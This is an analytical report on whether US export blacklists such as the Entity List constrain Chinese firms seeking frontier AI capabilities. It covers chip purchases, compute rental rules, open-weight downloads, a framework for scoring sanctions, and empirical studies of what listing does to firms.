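# Do Blacklists Constrain Actors Who Seek Frontier AI Capabilities?

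## What each kind of blacklist forbids

A blacklist, or designation list, names parties with whom its issuer forbids some dealings or allows them only by permission. Governments use such lists to cut companies, research institutes and individuals off from goods, money or customers. Private firms keep them too. For example, a chipmaker may refuse to supply certain buyers, and an AI company may close certain accounts. The most prominent list in technology is the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exporters may not send US-controlled items without a licence. The US Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List is harsher because it freezes a party's US assets and bars US persons from dealing with it. US officials increasingly use such lists in the contest with China over frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time.

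An organisation can acquire frontier AI capability in several ways. It can buy the specialised processors, mostly Nvidia's, on which developers train and run large models, and build its own model. It can rent time on the same processors in someone else's data centre, often in another country, which export lawyers call remote access to compute. It can open an account with an AI company and send queries to a finished model. If it collects the answers in bulk, it can train its own model on them, a technique called distillation that lets a weaker model pick up some of a stronger one's abilities. It can also obtain a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Developers of open-weight models publish these for anyone to download and run, but an outsider would have to steal the weights of closed models, which developers keep secret.

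Export law developed to control shipments, and only some of these routes involve one. For example, a customer who queries a model over the internet receives neither a chip nor the model's weights.

### How the Entity List works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the Entity List, first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about parties that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), the grounds for listing have since widened to include any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The regulation that sets the test, *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a foreign party has been involved in such activity or poses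 a significant risk of becoming involved. This is a much lower standard than a court would require for a conviction. The party need not have broken US export law or even handled US goods. The regulation does not allow BIS to list US persons.

The End-User Review Committee decides which companies to add to the list. Under BIS regulations, Commerce chairs the committee, State, Defense and Energy have seats, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. Staff at a federal agency usually write up the case against a company, and the committee adds it if a majority votes in favor, according to RFA's *Explained*, a 2024 guide by the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia. The addition puts no new duty on exporters until BIS publishes an entry in the Federal Register. In June, Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that the interagency panel had approved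 adding DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the Trump administration was holding back to avoid friction with Beijing.

Once the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds a party to its Entity List, anyone, American or foreign, needs a licence to send that party an item "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations). A licence is also required when the listed party is only the purchaser or the freight forwarder, so a listed company cannot lawfully act as buying agent for an unlisted one unless BIS agrees. The EAR cover goods, software and technical know-how of US origin and, under the foreign direct product rule, some goods that foreign factories make with US technology or equipment. Many entries apply to every item subject to the EAR, including items that the exporter could ship to an unlisted neighbour without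 a licence, while others name a narrower set. The exceptions that normally let exporters ship without a licence are almost never available for listed parties.

Most entries also carry a presumption of denial, which means that officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis of the December 2024 chip rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this presumption as the mechanism behind what people call a ban. The law still allows officials to grant a licence, which leaves the government some room to bargain or make exceptions.

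In the latest known additions, on 25 November 2026, BIS listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), six have ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company whose Nvidia chip purchases US investigators had been examining since 2024, and the seventh, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. All seven entries require a licence for every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. BIS's stated ground is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS does not state in the rule that any diversion took place, and Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips.

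A US company may still buy from a listed company, and BIS has no jurisdiction over imports, though other laws may apply to them. A bank may wire money to a listed company, provided the payment does not finance an unlawful export. A US laboratory may do fundamental research with a listed university as long as the work stays publishable. A listing does not by itself extend to legally separate subsidiaries and sister companies. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would have covered those at least half owned by listed parties, but BIS has suspended it. A front company that buys for a listed party while hiding the connection is very likely breaking the law, and BIS can privately tell an exporter that sales to a particular buyer need a licence for that reason.

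BIS treats any transaction with a listed party as a red flag that calls for extra checks, and many companies go well beyond what the law demands. Craig Phildius, a former BIS official, told RFA that a lot of companies "will simply not do business with them". Some of this caution comes from enforcement. In November 2024 US authorities fined the chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000 for selling to SJ Semiconductor, a listed Chinese company. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) found that six of the seven export enforcement actions the government had brought in 2026 by late June stemmed from Entity List violations. The commercial effect of a listing can therefore be larger than its legal effect, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the licence requirement.

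### How large the list has become

The list began with four firms. By January 2026 it held 3,313 parties from 88 countries, according to *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026). The paper counts 1,097 parties from China, slightly fewer from Russia, and far fewer from the United Arab Emirates (186), Pakistan (181) and Iran (103). Its statistical analysis starts from a larger group, the 1,227 entries in the government's screening database with an address in China.

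Most of the Chinese entries are recent. Before 2018, BIS never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year. Since then it has averaged 140 a year, with 204 in 2020, 183 in 2023 and 308 in 2024. Across all countries, BIS made the most additions in 2022, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine accounted for much of the increase. From 2018 to 2024, BIS made additions every 35 days on average, according to Koren and Spicher. It made none between October 2025 and 26 June 2026, the longest gap since 2008, so the January total had not grown by then. That total excludes the seven companies listed in November.

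### Buying chips and renting them

An unlisted Chinese developer faces much the same barrier to buying Nvidia's most advanced AI chips as one on the Entity List. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send such chips to anyone in China, and since October 2023 it has also required one to send them to the overseas offices of companies headquartered there.

Listing matters more for chips a step below the most advanced. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed the country-wide policy on exporting Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and anything weaker to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A listed buyer would still have to overcome the presumption of denial in its own entry. An entry can therefore decide whether a buyer has a realistic chance of a licence for these chips. It also covers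 the ordinary servers, components and software that the country-wide chip rules don't restrict.

Renting is harder for a list to stop, because a data centre in Malaysia can sell time on its own chips over the internet without shipping anything to the customer. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could rent time on one. Whether this was lawful is disputed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note by an international law firm, calls the government's recent claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

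A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 directly addresses the renting of compute. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H200 rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s, in one building or across linked sites. Operators that already sold such access have 90 days to get a licence. The rule does not cover commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts for users of shops and social media.

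This rule applies to customers based on where they are headquartered, so the government doesn't have to identify and list each Chinese renter. Data centres, however, now have to find out who owns their customers. The text of the rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), includes addition to the Entity List among the consequences that the Commerce Department may impose on foreign parties involved in evasion.

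### Downloading a listed company's model

The export regulations (EAR) do not cover published material. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as it stood in August 2026, unclassified software or technology counts as published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", including by posting it on an open website. The rule has narrow exceptions for certain encryption software and for files that a machine tool can use to make firearms. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, bases its guidance on this provision.

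A US firm may therefore download and run an open-weight model from a company on the Entity List. This is an inference from general rules, because neither the FAQs nor the provision on published software mentions AI models. Two independent reasons support it. The EAR do not govern weights that anyone may copy and pass on. Even if they did, the Entity List restricts what goes to the listed party, and a download only brings something in.

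A US engineer who uploads unpublished source code to a listed company's hosted service, however, is sending the company technology. The upload seems to need a licence if the company's entry covers all items subject to the EAR.

The rule on published material also lets a company on the Entity List download American open-weight models as freely as anyone else. The exemption is less certain to apply if the American developer attaches conditions on redistribution, since it depends on there being none.

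The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export class for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and required a licence to send them anywhere in the world. The class did not cover open-weight models, as the law firm Perkins Coie noted at the time. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the class. Unpublished American weights presumably still count as technology that a listed party cannot receive without a licence. A list can be used only to punish theft of the weights afterwards, since thieves do not apply for licences.

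### The other lists, and measures that are not lists

Of the official lists, the SDN List comes closest to a full cut-off because it covers payments and purchases as well as sales. Listing an AI developer there would stop US companies from subscribing to its services or investing in it, both of which an Entity List entry leaves legal. The Treasury has listed many Chinese firms, but largely over weapons proliferation or dealings with countries such as Iran, North Korea and Russia, so Albertson and colleagues left the SDN List out of their study.

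BIS runs two narrower lists alongside the Entity List. The Military End-User List requires a licence for specified items going to organisations that serve a foreign military. The Unverified List names parties on whom BIS could not complete an end-use check, a visit or inquiry to confirm that goods are where the exporter said they would be. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions when shipping to an unverified party, and a party that refuses a check for 60 days moves to the Entity List. The Pentagon's Section 1260H list, named after a clause in a defence spending law, covers roughly 100 Chinese firms it regards as military companies. The list restricts defence contractors from doing business with these firms but has no direct effect on exports.

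The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 requires the president to report to Congress the foreign parties that knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant thefts of American trade secrets that threaten US security or economic health. For each company on that report, the president must choose at least five of twelve penalties, which include freezing its assets and adding it to the Entity List. The theft of model weights easily fits this description, but distillation fits it less well because the copier works from answers that the model's owner sent to a customer.

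Private companies can act on their own, sometimes well before the government does. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, seventeen months before BIS listed the company. AI companies close the accounts of users who break their terms of service. An account ban is the only measure here that acts directly on querying and distillation, but it binds only the company that imposes it, so the user can still legally go to a competitor. In a public accusation, or naming and shaming, a company or government publicly says that a rival copied or misused a model. The accusation doesn't itself deny the target anything, and any harm to the accused depends on how customers, investors and officials respond.

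| Measure | Issuer | What it denies | To whom | Route it can touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce (BIS) | Items subject to the EAR, without a licence | Named foreign parties | Buying chips; receiving closed weights |
| Military End-User List | Commerce (BIS) | Specified items, without a licence | Organisations serving a foreign military | Buying some chips and equipment |
| Unverified List | Commerce (BIS) | Licence exceptions | Parties BIS could not check | Buying chips, with more paperwork |
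| SDN List | Treasury | US assets and dealings with US persons | Named parties | Paying for chips, compute or accounts |
| Section 1260H list | Pentagon | Business with US defence contractors | Chinese firms it regards as military | None directly |
| Intellectual property act of 2022 | President | At least five penalties from a menu | Foreign companies tied to trade-secret theft | Stealing weights, after the event |
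| Account ban | An AI company | Its own service | Users who break its terms | Querying and distilling |
| Public accusation | Anyone | Nothing in law | The accused | None directly |

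## Deciding what would count as constraint

A government may blacklist a company to change its behaviour, for example to stop it supplying an army. It may expect no such change and want only to make the company's work slower or more expensive. Or it may want to show its disapproval publicly. Sanctions researchers call these aims coercing, constraining and signalling. Biersteker and van Bergeijk point out in *How and when do sanctions work?* that a measure can fail to coerce but still constrain, so an evaluator has to judge each aim separately.

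Suppose the United States listed a Chinese AI developer that sells to the military. If the developer dropped its military contracts, the listing coerced it. If it kept the contracts but released its next model six months late because it couldn't get enough processors, the listing constrained it. If the only effect was that foreign universities and investors began to avoid it, the listing worked only as a signal. Constraint is probably the realistic aim for most listings over frontier AI, since few companies or states committed to the technology will give it up under pressure. Biersteker and van Bergeijk recommend constraining measures for such targets.

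Sometimes a listing matters most for its effect on companies that are not listed. *Hard Targets* (Herbert and Bird, 2023), a study of sanctions against organised crime, uses the word "shape" for the aim of changing the calculations of people outside the list. The November 2026 listing of Megaspeed's affiliates could work this way if it led other data centres in the region to turn away doubtful customers, even if the affiliates themselves reopened under new names. An evaluator who looked only at the listed companies would miss that effect.

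### How often UN sanctions achieved each aim

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and practitioners led by Thomas Biersteker and Sue Eckert, scored UN sanctions by these aims. It studied the targeted sanctions that the Security Council imposed on 23 countries or groups after 1991 and divided them into 63 episodes. It counted a new episode whenever the Council significantly changed the measures, their target or their purpose.

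In the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's codebook (2019), each aim gets two scores per episode. The outcome score for constraint runs from 1 to 5. A 2 means that the target can manage the extra cost, perhaps because evasion is easy. A 3 means that costs rose slightly, which coders infer from delays or from trade diverted through third countries. A 5 requires significantly higher costs, a changed strategy and signs that the target is in difficulty. The contribution score, from 0 to 5, rates how much the UN sanctions contributed to the outcome compared with diplomacy, force or other countries' sanctions.

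An episode counts as effective only if the outcome scores at least 4 and the sanctions' contribution to it scores at least 3. If the outcome scores 3 and the contribution at least 3, the episode counts as mixed. Everything else counts as ineffective. A rebel army that collapses because it lost a war therefore doesn't count as a success for the sanctions.

Biersteker (2015), in *UN sanctions and peace negotiations*, gives the results:

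| Share of episodes rated | Coercing | Constraining | Signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 10% | 27% | 27% |
| Mixed | 10% | 17% | 30% |
| Ineffective | 80% | 56% | 43% |

How often sanctions constrained their targets varied with the problem they addressed. Sanctions against terrorism did so in two-thirds of episodes, and al-Qaida almost stopped moving money through ordinary banks after 2001. In the seven episodes where the Council mainly wanted to stop nuclear proliferation in Iran and North Korea, the sanctions achieved none of the three aims.

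Those seven episodes look most like an attempt to keep AI chips from a determined, state-backed buyer. But they come from only two countries, and the scores stop at January 2014, according to *Targeted Sanctions*, the project's web page at the Graduate Institute, Geneva. The scores therefore don't cover the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Biersteker notes that many observers think the promise of sanctions relief played an important part in those talks.

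The rates are also a poor guide to the effect of a US list. They may overstate it because UN sanctions bind every member state, while the Entity List is one country's measure and is easier to trade around. They may understate it because embargoes hurt more when the buyer cannot replace the product, and the leading AI chips have few substitutes. The scores also rest on what the consortium calls "thousands of semi-subjective judgments". They are best read as a warning that coercion usually fails and that constraint, though more common, is far from assured.

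### How a target can evade a list and still lose

The coders also looked for eight forms of evasion, including front companies and forged documents, and seven forms of what they call coping, including stockpiling and trade through third countries. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012), an early report on the project, found that targets evaded even relatively effective measures. In the final data, corruption or crime rose in 69 percent of episodes, and Biersteker links the rise to the strong incentive to evade that any prohibition creates. The figure is only an indirect indication of how common evasion was, since evasion need not leave visible crime.

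Evidence of evasion does not show that a measure failed. The replacement share, which is the part of the supply lost through a listing that the target recovers by other routes, is more useful. If the share is 100 percent, the list has only moved the trade, and if it is zero, the target has recovered nothing. Anywhere in between, the target has evaded the list but still lost some supply.

A hypothetical lab has money for 10,000 chips at the normal price when a listing ends all its lawful purchases. Brokers offer the same chips at 1.5 times the price, so the lab's money now buys 6,667. Customs officers seize a tenth of those, with no refund, which leaves 6,000, a replacement share of 60 percent. A journalist who photographed the 6,000 chips in the lab's data centre would have proof of evasion, but the lab would still have 4,000 fewer chips than it could have bought without the listing.

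With a fixed budget, the replacement share is the fraction of chips that escapes seizure divided by the price multiple, here 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. The result is quite sensitive to both numbers, and to whether the lab has any other source:

| Hypothetical case | Chips obtained | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Brokers charge 3 times the price; officers seize a quarter | 2,500 | 75% |
| Brokers charge 1.5 times the price; officers seize a tenth | 6,000 | 40% |
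| As above, but the lab can still rent 8,000 chips abroad at no extra cost | 9,200 | 8% |
| Brokers charge 1.05 times the price; officers seize nothing | 9,524 | 5% |
| Brokers charge 1.5 times the price and officers seize a tenth, but the lab raises two-thirds more money | 10,000 | None in chips |

The loss nearly vanishes when smuggling is cheap and safe, or when the list leaves a large lawful route open. A lab with a rich parent company or a generous state can also make up for a shortage of chips by paying more for them. It then has less to spend on staff and electricity, but its research may not slow at all, even if slowing it was the government's aim. Which case is closest to the truth depends on brokers' prices and volumes, and estimates of those come later, with the evidence on smuggling.

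Delay adds to the loss. Suppose the brokers take six months longer than a lawful seller, and the lab would have used its chips for four years and will still retire them on the same date. The original order would have given it 480,000 chip-months. Instead it gets 6,000 chips for 42 months, or 252,000 chip-months, so the loss grows from 40 to 47.5 percent.

A lab trying to match the leaders loses more. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled public data on about 500 systems and found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months. At that pace, a cluster that starts six months late has about 63 percent of the performance, relative to the leading system, that it would have had on time. For the hypothetical lab, which also has 6,000 chips instead of 10,000, the figure is about 38 percent.

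The size of the loss also depends on the starting point. The example assumed that the lab could buy freely before the listing, but US rules already stop unlisted Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips without a licence, as the previous section explained. Suppose the lab was already paying brokers 1.5 times the price and receiving 6,000 chips, and the listing made brokers more nervous, raising the price to 1.6 times. The lab would then receive 5,625 chips, 44 percent fewer than it could have bought in a free market. But the listing would account for only 375 of the lost chips, about 6 percent of what the lab was getting before. An evaluator who attributed the whole 44 percent to the listing would mostly be measuring the effect of the country-wide controls.

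A lab can also adjust in ways that a count of American chips doesn't capture, such as writing more efficient software or moving to Chinese processors. These changes take time, so a loss in the first year may shrink later. The Loop's *The limits of sanctions in a multipolar era* describes sanctions as feeding parallel networks of trade and finance instead of winning compliance. Biersteker and van Bergeijk found that about 40 percent of the sanctions that changed a target's behaviour did so in the first year, while more than 60 percent of the failures had lasted over three years. This is partly because governments tend to lift sanctions that have worked, so most failures are bound to be long-running.

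### Why simple comparisons mislead

Pilz and colleagues note that Chinese announcements of new supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s frequently led to US sanctions. BIS listed the computer maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centres over concerns about military use. These organisations drew attention because they had just built something impressive, so they are not a random sample, and comparing them with ordinary companies would be misleading.

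Suppose a listed company grew by 50 percent in the year before its listing and by 30 percent in the year after. The listing seems to have reduced its growth by 20 percentage points. But if similar unlisted companies that had also been growing by 50 percent slowed to 35 percent, the listing accounts for only 5 points of the slowdown. If the evaluator instead compares the company with the average firm in its industry, which grew by 10 percent, the listing will seem harmless. The losses that Albertson and colleagues measured, which the next section reports, therefore depend heavily on their choice of comparison companies.

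Both a company's growth and the suspicions BIS has about it can bias the result. A company that BIS suspects of serving the Chinese military may have state customers who keep buying from it whatever the United States does, and their orders would hide some of the damage from blacklisting.

The firms that US officials had approved for listing by June 2026, but had not listed, are a flawed comparison group. They resemble the listed firms in that the same panel judged that they belonged on the list. But the news was public, so DeepSeek and the others had reason to prepare and were no longer behaving like companies that expected to stay off the list.

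The political scientist Daniel Drezner did much to draw attention to a wider problem here, that the threat of sanctions may achieve more than the sanctions themselves. Biersteker and van Bergeijk reason that a target that takes the threat seriously and cannot withstand the sanctions will give way before they are imposed. The remaining targets either doubted the threat or decided to endure the sanctions, so a study of imposed sanctions covers mostly hard cases. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium recorded threats only where sanctions followed, so its 10 percent success rate for coercion leaves out cases where the threat alone was enough. A study that counted only published Entity List entries would have the same gap.

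A threat can also weaken the constraint that follows, because a target that expects sanctions stocks up and looks for other suppliers. For example, a company that normally buys 1,000 chips a quarter might hear that a listing is near, buy 3,000 in one quarter, and buy none in the next two. A comparison of the quarters just before and just after the listing would show purchases falling from 3,000 to zero, even though the company bought the same number over the three quarters as it would have without the listing.

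Suppliers react early too. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list seventeen months before BIS listed the affiliated companies. An evaluator who began tracking Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed in November 2026 would probably see little change and might conclude that the government's action had no effect. It would be more accurate, though harder, to ask whether Nvidia would have stopped selling without an official investigation.

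Secrecy can make a target look more constrained than it is. Pilz and colleagues think the listings are the likely reason China released less information about its AI supercomputers. In 2022 China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers. To anyone who relied on that ranking, Chinese progress would seem to halt in the year the United States introduced its controls on AI chips.

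Pilz and colleagues report that the secrecy had only a limited effect on their data, which they gathered from many sources. They added fewer Chinese systems in 2021 and 2022, but the number rose again in 2024. From 2020 to 2024, their coverage stayed between 10 and 20 percent of China's total AI computing performance, as estimated by the market research firm IDC.

That is reassuring about broad trends but not about any single company. Coverage doubled from 10 to 20 percent between 2023 and 2024, so the Chinese total in their data grew about 3.5 times while IDC's estimate grew about 1.7 times. An error of that size could easily hide a 40 percent loss at one lab. Their data also include only about 2 percent of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. The researchers withheld their method for finding Chinese systems because some Chinese websites cited in earlier reports were later censored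 or replaced with malware.

### What an evaluator has to observe

The later sections rarely have evidence on every item below for a particular target, and a missing item limits the conclusions we can draw from the others.

1. The aim of the listing, stated precisely enough that it could fail. Sabatini and Isard (2025) recommend that governments set a limited goal and publish it from the start. BIS's ground for listing Megaspeed's affiliates, a "significant risk" of diversion, explains why it acted but doesn't set a result to aim for. In such a case the evaluator should write down the aim before looking at the data.
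2. What the target would have obtained without the listing, given the other controls already in force.
3. What it actually obtained, by every route: lawful purchases, brokers, rented processors and domestic substitutes.
4. The price it paid and the date on which the supply arrived.
5. The date when the target and its suppliers first had reason to expect a listing, which may be long before the official one.
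6. How companies that resembled the target before that date, and stayed off the list, did afterwards.
7. Whether the target began to disclose less, and what sources that don't depend on its cooperation show.
8. What the target did with its supply, such as the models it released, the contracts it kept and the customers it lost. REDRESS's *Evaluating Targeted Sanctions* (2023), a guide to judging human rights sanctions, cautions that numbers such as the value of frozen funds are hard to obtain and give an inaccurate picture by themselves.

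## What listing does to a company's size and research

Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, have made the most direct measurement of how an Entity List entry affects a Chinese company. They searched Orbis, Moody's database of company accounts, for the list's 1,227 Chinese entries. Orbis had some financial data on 660 of them, but only 149 had enough for the analysis (a note to one table gives 143).

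Each of the 149 firms had at least three years of accounts after its listing. The data stop in 2024, so the sample excludes any firm BIS listed after 2022, including the 491 Chinese firms it added in 2023 and 2024, when the country-wide controls on AI chips were already in force. The sampled firms are also much smaller than the best-known listed companies. Before listing, they averaged about 640 employees and annual revenue of 700 million yuan, roughly $100 million. The spread around that average is too narrow for the sample to include a company as large as Huawei.

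### How much the listed firms lost

Albertson and colleagues used difference-in-differences, the comparison with similar unlisted firms described in the previous section. It measures a loss as a share of what a firm would otherwise have earned. If a listed firm's revenue fell by 10 percent while that of similar firms grew by 50 percent, the listing cost it 40 percent.

BIS listed these firms in different years, which economists call staggered treatment. This complicates the comparison because a firm listed in 2016 may still be losing sales because of its own listing when BIS lists another firm in 2019. Comparing the two would then understate the harm from the 2019 listing. Albertson and colleagues therefore used a version of a method that the economists Callaway and Sant'Anna developed. It compares each year's newly listed firms only with firms that BIS had not yet listed, then averages the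 results across years.

The comparison firms came from a pool of about 115,000 unlisted Chinese companies in the same 57 industries. Albertson and colleagues narrowed the pool to 2,131 and gave more weight to those that most resembled the listed firms. They also checked that the two groups had followed similar paths before the listings. These are the average differences over the five years after listing:

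| Measure | Change caused by listing |
|---|---|
| Intangible assets (patents, licences, goodwill) | −61% |
| Revenue | −58% |
| Cash | −51% |
| Cost of goods sold | −44% |
| Short-term debts | −42% |
| Total assets | −36% |
| Employees | −33% |
| Profit; solvency ratio; ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts | No significant change |

The losses grew with time. Revenue was 35 percent lower than expected in the first year and 82 percent lower in the fifth, while the employment gap widened from 17 to 64 percent. The fifth-year figures are less certain because only firms listed before 2020 have five years of accounts, and BIS had listed few Chinese firms by then. Some of the apparent growth in losses may come from the change in which firms are in the sample.

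The solvency ratio, the share of a company's assets financed by its owners rather than by borrowing, is weak evidence about survival. Firms that closed soon after being listed never entered the sample, and Orbis doesn't distinguish firms that failed from those that stopped reporting. The profit result is also hard to interpret because Albertson and colleagues analysed the logarithm of profit. A loss has no logarithm, so the worst years may be missing from the analysis.

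Albertson and colleagues also used a second method, repeatedly pairing each listed firm with a similar firm drawn at random from its industry. The results also showed losses, and the method let them look at industries separately, though only for three years after listing. Revenue fell in every industry, and fastest in electronics and computers. Computer firms cut staff roughly in line with their lost sales. Electronics firms kept more staff for each yuan of sales, and their costs rose. Neither group's total assets changed significantly, and Albertson and colleagues suggest that state support or easier access to domestic loans may have protected some of these firms.

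An entry restricts only what a company can buy, but Albertson and colleagues suggest three ways it could cause such a large fall in sales. The company's products may get worse without American components, customers may avoid a supplier that looks risky, or the company may be unable to make enough to fill its orders. The accounts don't show which it was.

### Business that moved to a related company

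Another possibility is that the business moved to a related company that isn't on the list. Albertson and colleagues conclude from the losses that listed firms have few ways around their dependence on US supplies. Their data don't fully support this conclusion because, as they acknowledge in a footnote to it, the data "do not allow us to systematically observe" whether listed firms set up new entities to get around the restrictions or to hold their intellectual property.

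On average, a company that would have had sales of 100 million yuan has 42 million after it is listed. Its group loses 58 million yuan in sales if no other company in the group picks up the missing sales, 29 million if an unlisted sister company picks up half of them, and nothing beyond the trouble of reorganising if the sister company picks up all of them. The listed company's accounts would be identical in all three cases. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, moving sales to a sister company can be legal if the sister company doesn't buy US-controlled goods for the listed one.

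The evidence that listing harmed firms, rather than leading them to move business to sister companies, is strongest in electronics, where costs rose while sales fell. That fits a firm that has to pay more for scarce parts or redesign its products around worse ones. If the firm had moved its business to a sister company, its costs would have fallen too. In computers, staff and sales fell together, which could mean either that the firm shrank or that it transferred a whole division. Outside electronics, computers and electrical equipment, costs fell along with sales, which is equally ambiguous.

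It is also odd that firms listed for a long time could lose 82 percent of their expected sales and still have ordinary balance sheets. Relocation would explain this, but so would a sample that includes only firms that survived.

Albertson and colleagues cite *Export controls and innovation transfer within Chinese business groups* (He and Lyu, 2025), which found that when BIS listed one member of a business group, innovation increased at the other members. This result concerns research, not sales, but it is what we would expect if groups moved sensitive work away from the listed company.

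An evaluator could close part of the gap with group accounts, which combine a parent company with its subsidiaries. These would still miss front companies with hidden owners. Finding those takes corporate records and customs data, which a later section covers. Until someone does this for the 149 firms, the 58 percent is best read as an estimate of what the named company lost. The group behind it probably lost less, but no one has measured the difference.

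### When the state makes up the loss

A government can also replace what a company loses when it is listed. Most of the evidence comes from Russia, where the United States and the European Union began sanctioning named firms in 2014 over the annexation of Crimea. These measures froze assets or limited access to finance and technology, so they were closer to the SDN List than to the Entity List.

Ahn and Ludema (2019), in *The sword and the shield*, found that sanctioned firms lost revenue, assets and staff compared with unsanctioned firms in the same country and industry. In a 2022 presentation of the research, Ahn put the average losses at a quarter of revenue, half of asset value and a third of employees. The analysis covered about 81,000 companies, including 545 sanctioned ones and their subsidiaries.

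For firms that the Russian government considered strategic, which Ahn and Ludema identified from three official lists, the estimated loss of revenue disappeared, and the losses of assets and employees were about half as large. The government had given some of these firms contracts, loan guarantees and tax breaks. Only 40 of the 584 companies that Ahn and Ludema identified as sanctioned were on the strategic lists, so this result depends on a fairly small group.

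Ahn argues that the money the government spent protecting those firms is part of the damage, so looking at the firms alone would wrongly suggest that the sanctions had failed. He cites the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that a bullet stopped by an expensive bullet-proof vest has still cost the person who had to buy the vest. Ahn puts the losses of the sanctioned firms at about $95 billion and the cost of shielding the strategic ones at another $77 billion, which together equal 7.5 percent of Russia's 2013 GDP.

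Nigmatulina (2022), in *Sanctions and misallocation. How sanctioned firms won and Russia lost*, used data on more than 600,000 Russian firms and found that the sanctioned ones ended up with 35 percent more capital and 21 percent more revenue than they would have had without sanctions. In a 2023 draft, she attributed the gain to state support that outweighed the harm from sanctions. Government contracts and credit increased for both private and state-owned targets, and subsidies increased for the state-owned ones. Because this support went to firms that already had more capital than they could use well, she estimates that it lowered Russia's productivity by between a third of a percent and 1 percent.

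The two studies disagree about revenue, although both used difference-in-differences and covered the same sanctions. Nigmatulina attributes this to Ahn and Ludema's inclusion of foreign companies owned by sanctioned Russians. She argues that Western governments had frozen these companies' assets and that Moscow had less reason or ability to help them. Ahn's presentation is consistent with this, since only about three-quarters of the companies in the analysis were in Russia. Nigmatulina's sample contains only firms based in Russia and follows them through 2020, while Ahn and Ludema's ends in 2016. Her estimate is probably the better guide to what happens to a company at home, under a government that wants to keep it going.

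State help has limits, however. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025), which Nigmatulina co-wrote, examines the much broader export bans that followed the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Russia rerouted a good deal of trade through third countries, but its total imports of the banned products fell by 27 percent through 2023. Firms that had relied on those imports lost 14 percent of their output, and their sales to the government fell too. The bans covered products rather than a short list of firms, and it is much harder for a state to rescue every affected firm at once.

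The Chinese estimates include the effects of any state contracts or loans to the listed firms, and they still show large losses. This may be because the typical firm in that sample was a mid-sized manufacturer that Beijing had no special reason to save. A leading AI developer would probably be treated more like the strategic Russian firms. A state contract would give it money but not chips, so its revenue could rise while its access to chips got worse. Its sales would therefore be a fairly poor measure of whether the listing had slowed it down.

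### Whether more research meant more capability

Several studies have found that Chinese companies responded to a listing by doing more research. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that a listing raised the research intensity of publicly traded Chinese manufacturers by 16.58 percent in the following year. They attributed the rise to government subsidies, changes in inventory and a greater willingness to take risks. They also found a larger effect in state-owned firms. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found increases in research input and patent applications between 2017 and 2022.

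Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of sales, so it rises when sales fall faster than research spending. If a firm loses 35 percent of its revenue, the first-year loss that Albertson and colleagues estimated, and keeps its research budget unchanged, its intensity rises by 54 percent. If its intensity rises by only 16.58 percent after the same loss, it is spending about 24 percent less on research than before. The 35 percent and 16.58 percent estimates come from different sets of firms, and publicly traded manufacturers may well have lost less revenue than the firms in Orbis. But the example shows why a rise in intensity does not establish that a firm did more research.

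In *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, Hayakawa and Yang (2025) matched listed firms with similar unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022 and found that listing raised neither research spending nor research intensity.

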